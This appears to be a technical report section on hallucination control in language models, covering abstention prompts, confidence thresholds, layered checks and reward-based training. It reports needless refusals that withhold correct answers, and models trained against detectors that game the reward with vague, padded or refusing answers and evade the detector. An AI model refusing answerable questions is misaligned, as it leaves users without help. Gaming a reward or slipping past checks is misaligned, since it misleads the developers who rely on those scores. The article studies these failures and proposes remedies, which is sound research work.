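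The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. The last column is calculated by applying the announced payoffs to the published figures.

| Method | Coverage | Wrong among answers shown | Errors withheld | Correct answers kept | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% | −0.05 |
| Prompt to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% | 0.45 |
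| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% | 0.37 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% | 0.34 |

Low coverage alone does not prove that a system abstains too much, so the company first has to decide what an abstention is worth. Zong and colleagues consider the plain "I don't know" prompt too cautious because it withheld more than half of the correct answers. Under the payoffs they announced, however, it was the only method that scored higher than declining every question, which would earn 0.40 points. If abstaining earned nothing, the plain prompt would tie with I-CALM at 0.16.

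However, the plain prompt's effect varied widely between the two models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, while Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2%. With I-CALM, they answered 71% and 45%, respectively.

I-CALM's advantage over a simple threshold on stated confidence varied widely between models. The researchers measured how much more often a model abstained on questions it would have got wrong than on those it would have got right. They report an average improvement of 28.7% over the threshold, but the changes for the three models were −8%, +16% and, for Llama, the weakest model, +78%.

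The models also didn't use the payoffs to calculate when to answer. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 should raise the confidence threshold for answering from 0.70 to above 0.99, but GPT-5 mini withheld about the same share of its errors as before (47% against 48%). When the reward for abstaining rose from 0.4 to 40, it withheld 78% of its errors. It should never have answered in that case, because answering earned at most 1, but it still gave 68% of the correct answers it knew. A company can make a model more or less cautious by stating payoffs, but it has to measure the result because the model may not follow the rule. Training a model with such payoffs is a separate method.

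### Needless refusals

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the 2025 paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. The difficulty is abstaining on the right questions. A system over-abstains when it declines questions it would have answered correctly, and a test that counts only hallucinations can't detect this.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, measured both kinds of error in a system that combined an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient with a gate that could block answers. The gate based its decision on the average of three signals: whether repeated samples disagreed, whether rewording the question changed the answer, and whether few of the answer's words appeared in the source. Either safeguard was enough to make the system abstain.

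On 50 test questions, the combination reduced the hallucination rate from 30–50% to 0–4%, depending on the model. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each declined one of the ten questions they had enough information to answer. With only ten such questions, each model's true rate of needless refusal could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The gate alone answered all ten of those questions, but it failed when two sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini consistently picked one side and repeated its wording, so all three signals looked good, and the gate let through an unsupported answer on seven of ten such questions. The instruction alone caught all of these. For both GPT-4o models, the instruction alone matched the combination's results on the 50 questions, while the combination needed about 22 model calls per question. The gate was more useful with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.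 On 100 further questions without any source, that model followed the instruction to abstain only 62 times, while the gate blocked all 100 answers.

The mix of questions also inflates the scores of cautious systems. Abstaining was the right response to 40 of the 50 questions, so a system that declined every question would have scored 80%. But most questions to the policy assistant have an answer, and at a needless refusal rate of 10% it would withhold 90 of its 900 sound answers.

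### Several checks in a row

Some companies combine all of these actions in one design. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe a system called HALO, from the software company FlowX.AI, where they work. It has six layers:

1. The model answers from approved documents.
2. A fixed workflow limits what the model can do.
3. A judge model and several ordinary programs check the output.
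4. If the scores are too low, the system says it lacks the information, searches again or passes the case to a person.
5. A log records every step.
6. Continuous monitoring looks for changes in quality.

The ordinary programs are the part of the design most useful to other builders. When the system extracts an amount from an invoice, a program looks for that amount in the invoice text and checks that the individual items add up to the total. The program rejects an invented amount that it can't find in the text, even if the amount looks plausible enough that a judge model might accept it.

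By "zero hallucination" in their title, Răduță and colleagues mean that the system should catch, flag or correct each error before it does harm, not that the model never errs. In their example, an insurer's hallucination rate falls from 0.28 to 0.08 after the monitoring detects a problem and the system tests a fix. They say these figures are illustrative and not a customer's results, so the example isn't evidence that the design works.

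They also argue that the share of errors that escape every layer is the product of the shares that each layer misses. This is true only if the layers make independent mistakes, and it leaves out the correct answers that each layer blocks. Suppose the policy assistant adds a second, independent detector with the same error rates and withholds any answer that either detector flags. Wrong answers shown fall from 20 to 4, but correct answers shown fall from 810 to 729. At k = 4, the score drops from 730 to 713, and a third such detector would lower it to about 653. At k = 19, the second detector raises the score from 430 to 653, but a third would lower it to about 641.

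## Using the score as a penalty when training the model

Lowering the confidence estimate for a finished answer does not change the answer. A developer can also use the hallucination score during training, so that the model learns to write answers that score better. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some outputs more than others and adjusts the model to produce more like the highly rewarded ones.

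### How a score enters the reward

For each training question, the model writes several answers and the program gives each one a reward. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the program compares each reward with the group's average, then makes answers above the average more likely and those below less likely. The simplest reward based on a detector is 1 − h. Suppose the policy assistant's model writes four drafts about annual leave.

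| Draft | h | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days, by 31 March | 0.82 | 0.18 | −0.60 |
| Five days, by 31 March | 0.04 | 0.96 | +0.18 |
| "Some leave may carry over" | 0.01 | 0.99 | +0.21 |
| "I can't find this in the policies" | 0 | 1.00 | +0.22 |

Training on these rewards makes the wrong draft much less likely, as intended. But it favours the vague draft and the needless refusal slightly more than the correct answer, because they contain almost nothing the detector can flag. A penalty applied after the answer is written can't cause this problem, but a model trained on the penalty adapts to it, either by making fewer false statements or by making statements the detector can't flag.

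Developers usually combine the detector's score with other terms. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factuality score of the sentences in a model's reasoning to a reward for a correct final answer. Many developers also subtract a penalty based on how much the trained model's token probabilities differ from the original model's.

The reward can also be all or nothing. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to compare each whole answer with retrieved web pages. An answer earned 1 if the judge found no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so a refusal also earned 1. After this training, Qwen3-8B declined 55% of the questions in PopQA. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. The model therefore abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. It still gave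 more wrong answers than right ones, so if a wrong answer lost at least as many points as a correct one gained, the model would have scored higher by declining every question.

### Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning

Developers can also include a model's stated confidence in the reward if they know which training answers are right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* describes training Qwen3-4B this way on mathematics problems, whose final answers a program can check.

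The first attempt used the answer-or-abstain rule directly. The prompt stated a random confidence threshold, which determined the penalty for a wrong answer. The model hardly responded to the threshold, and it declined to answer too often even when wrong answers had no penalty.

The researchers then had the model answer every question and state a confidence p. The reward was

reward = y − (p − y)²

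where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score for one answer. With a confidence of 0.80, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward is 2pq − p². This is highest when p equals q, and its value is then q², so the model gains both from stating its confidence accurately and from being right more often.

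Like the Behavioral Alignment Score, the formula averages the answer-or-abstain rule over every threshold, but first rescales each reward to between −1 and 1.

#### Confidence in each claim

In another version, the model writes its solution as a series of claims and states a confidence for each one. The training data show only whether the final answer is right, so the program has to combine the confidences into a single p before it can calculate the reward. The researchers tried the product and the minimum of the confidences.

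Suppose a wrong solution contains ten claims, each with a confidence of 0.80. The product of the ten confidences is

p = 0.80¹⁰ = 0.107, or about 11%

The reward is then −0.01, almost no penalty, even though the model was 80% confident in every claim in a wrong solution. Training on the product can therefore leave the model overconfident about each claim.

If p is the minimum of the claims' confidences, it is 0.80 and the same solution loses 0.64. To lower p to 0.11, the model has to give at least one claim a confidence of 0.11. This encourages it to assign low confidence to the weakest claim.

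#### Results

The researchers tested the models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. A GPT-5 judge decided which individual claims were right.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, whole answers | Brier score, whole answers | AUROC, claims | Brier score, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary right-or-wrong reward | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.52 | – | – |
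| One confidence per answer | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.16 | – | – |
| Confidence per claim, product | 38.5% | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Confidence per claim, minimum | 38.4% | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.21 | – | – |

The small model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5's did, although GPT-5 solved far more problems. The ordinary reward raised accuracy almost as much as the new one but left the Brier score high, so most of the improvement in confidence came from the new reward.

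The minimum worked better for individual claims, as expected, but the confidence values were still poor. About 54% of that model's claims were right, and giving every claim a confidence of 0.54 would have produced the same Brier score of 0.25. A builder could use these confidences to rank claims but should convert them into probabilities before using them as a penalty.

Some of the improvement carried over to SimpleQA's factual questions, which weren't part of the training. The AUROC of the model that stated one confidence per answer rose from 0.56 to 0.70. However, the model answered only 6% of these questions correctly, and its calibration error of 0.46 suggests that its average confidence was around 50%. That error is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but clearly higher than Grok 4's 0.31, although the paper describes it as on a par with both.

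### Training abstention without labels

The Brier reward requires a known correct answer for every training question. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) tested whether a model's token probabilities could replace those known answers. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce target answers without a reward.

Each of six models first answered 700 short factual questions. A program ranked the answers by the average log-probability of their tokens. The training target was "I'm not sure" for the least confident answers and the model's own answer for the rest. A second version set the targets using correctness labels instead, so the model learned to say "I'm not sure" wherever it had been wrong. The table shows the share of wrong answers among the answers the models gave to 700 new questions.

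| Model | Original | Trained with labels | Trained without labels | Coverage without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

The researchers found no significant difference between the two versions on any model, but the test could have missed a fairly large one. At 9% coverage, Qwen3-4B answered only about 63 questions, so its error rate of 18.5% could be off by ten points in either direction. The label-free models also seem to have answered slightly fewer questions than the others, which would make their error rates look better.

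The low error rates came with the loss of many correct answers. Based on the published figures, and assuming the original Llama-3.1-8B answered every question, the label-free version withheld about 240 correct answers per 1,000 questions while avoiding about 380 wrong ones.

Confident errors are the method's main weakness, because the program keeps them as training targets and the model learns to repeat them. In one analysis, apparently at a less cautious threshold, 36% of all questions still received a wrong answer that was too confident for the method to catch.

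Asaria and colleagues didn't compare their trained models with the simpler option of withholding the original model's least confident answers.

### Training the model or selecting its answers

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared these two approaches using Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026). If t is the required confidence, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention earns 0. This is the answer-or-abstain rule on a different scale.

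For the first approach, the researchers used reinforcement learning to teach the model either to answer or to say "IDK". They tried four versions of the training, running each three times. For the second, they left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector, a fine-tuned copy of the model that estimates whether an answer is right. They trained it on 8,000 labelled answers to TriviaQA questions and calibrated its scores on 500 further questions. They also tested a simple filter that used the original model's calibrated P(True) score.

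The table averages the results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The researchers used NQ-Open only for testing.

| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: wrong among answers shown | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
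| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. Most of the extra coverage came at the stricter threshold, where the filter answered only 2 of 2,000 questions and the selector answered 21%. At a threshold of 0.65, both answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector's error rate was 16%, compared with 23% for the filter.

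On NQ-Open, the selector did worse than always abstaining. It was built and calibrated on TriviaQA, so a company would probably need labelled answers from its own subject. Automatic grading made every method look worse than it was. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and found 40 correct ones that exact matching had marked wrong. Correcting those labels hardly changed the selector's lead on TriviaQA, and its NQ-Open score stayed slightly below zero.

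The reinforcement-learning results varied so much between runs that no change to the training brought a clear gain. Part of the difficulty is that the model learns nothing about a stricter threshold t unless at least one of the sampled responses to a question is an abstention. Raising t from 0.65 to 0.85 lowers the reward for a right answer from 0.35 to 0.15 and the reward for a wrong one from −0.65 to −0.85, a drop of 0.20 in both cases. If all the responses are answers, the group's average reward also falls by 0.20, so the difference between each reward and the average, which the model learns from, stays the same.

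The selector was trained on 2,000 questions and the reinforcement learning used 504, so the study doesn't show that selection is better in general. But selection is easier to add to an existing system, and it avoids one risk of training because the answering model never adapts to the selector.

### Satisfying a detector without becoming more truthful

A model can raise the share of its claims that a detector marks as supported by making safer claims, without learning any new facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) saw this in early experiments at Meta, reported in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

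They tested several rewards on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share of claims supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share supported, plus a bonus for detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
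| Share supported, plus a bonus for relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The bonus for detail improved both of the detector's measures, but the answers got worse because the model padded them with true but less relevant statements. Choosing a reward by the detector's results alone would have meant picking the worst of the three.

Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a similar claim-by-claim reward led the model to make broad, trivially true statements. Qwen3-8B's win rate on a chat benchmark fell from 55% to 42% with this reward, but only to 54% with their all-or-nothing reward. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers when the penalty for drifting from the original model was too small. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

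#### Hallucination Self-Play

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Hallucination Self-Play* when they trained a generator to produce hallucinations, rather than avoid them, as practice material for a detector. They rewarded the generator for replies that the detector usually failed to flag. It learned to write faithful answers instead, which the detector had no reason to flag.

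The researchers then gave the reward only if a reply left out the correct answer or introduced a name that was in neither the question nor the documents. The generator began giving trivial replies and refusals, which also leave out the correct answer, so the final version subtracts a point for these. The researchers compared the versions by checking ten replies from each by hand.

| Safeguards | Real hallucinations | Average reward |
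|---|---|---|
| Both | 9 of 10 | 0.29 |
| No penalty for trivial replies | 7 of 10 | 0.33 |
| No check that the reply is hallucinated | 0 of 10 | 1.00 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 1.00 |

The samples are tiny, but the reward was highest when the training had failed completely. The published formula can't give a reward above 0.9, so the test without the check may have used a slightly different formula. A developer training an ordinary assistant wants faithful answers, so the first shortcut would be a success. Trivial replies and refusals are a risk in both cases.

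### Rewards and tests that are harder to game

The most direct fix is to reward useful content as well. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards an answer both for making true claims and for covering the relevant facts on a checklist. For the annual leave question, the checklist would contain the number of days and the deadline. If the developer adds the share of the checklist that each draft gets right to 1 − h, the correct draft earns 1.96, the refusal 1.00, the vague draft 0.99 and the wrong draft 0.68. Only the correct draft is now above the average of 1.16. For questions that the policies don't cover, the developer should reward the refusal instead.

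The weights need testing because a bonus for content can cause padding. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues combined all three of their terms, a small weight on detail gave a preference rate of 51.8%, but ten times that weight lowered it to 45.7%.

A second remedy is to judge the result with a detector that was not used in training. The Meta researchers used Llama-3.1-8B to judge relevance in training and GPT-4o in the final test. They also changed the models that extracted and checked claims, but the old and new models followed the same VeriScore procedure and may miss the same errors. A test against known answers is stronger. In *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026), the reward from the detector rose from about 0.14 to above 0.90 during training. The model could have achieved this by exploiting flaws in the detector, but the share of revisions that made an answer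 more correct also rose, from about 30% to around 60%.

The third remedy is fresh human labels. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had none and list this as a limitation, citing an estimated cost of $4 per long answer. At that price, 500 answers would cost $2,000, which a company could probably afford before replacing a model that its staff rely on. Reviewers need to label new answers from the trained model, because the old labelled answers don't contain its new mistakes. They should also count missing facts and needless refusals, and they shouldn't know which model wrote each answer.

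Probes need a further precaution, because training can change the activations that a probe takes as input. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) therefore ran its reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, Gemma-3-12B. It reports 58% fewer hallucinations, but only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer errors initially. The rest came from a system that flags likely errors and has the model correct or retract them. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the 10-point reduction didn't come from saying less.

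### Retesting the detector after training

Training a model against a detector can lower the detector's recall, even if the detector doesn't change. The policy assistant's detector catches 80 of 100 hallucinated answers. Suppose the company trains the model against it, and this removes three quarters of the hallucinations the detector catches but none of those it misses. Then 20 that it catches and 20 that it misses remain, so recall has fallen from 80% to 50%. The number of detected hallucinations has fallen by 75%, but the total has fallen by only 60%. If the model also learns to make 15 new errors that the detector misses, the total falls by 45% and recall is 36%.

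Prasad and colleagues retested the detector that flags errors in their system. It caught 56% of the hallucinations in the trained model's answers, and 85% of its flags were right. They don't report these figures for the original model, so it isn't clear how much of the low recall is due to training.

Retraining the detector can help, but it requires new examples. Yang and colleagues trained a detector for two rounds. Its average macro F1 fell from 83.3 after the first round to 73.6 after the second when the generator stayed the same, but rose from 83.8 to 84.4 when they updated the generator before each round.

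The company also has to recalculate the penalty. Before training, a pass from the detector raised the odds that an answer was right by a factor of 4.5. If recall falls to 50% and the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, a pass should raise them by a factor of only 1.8. A confidence system that still used the old figure would assign too much confidence to the errors that the model had learned to get past the detector.
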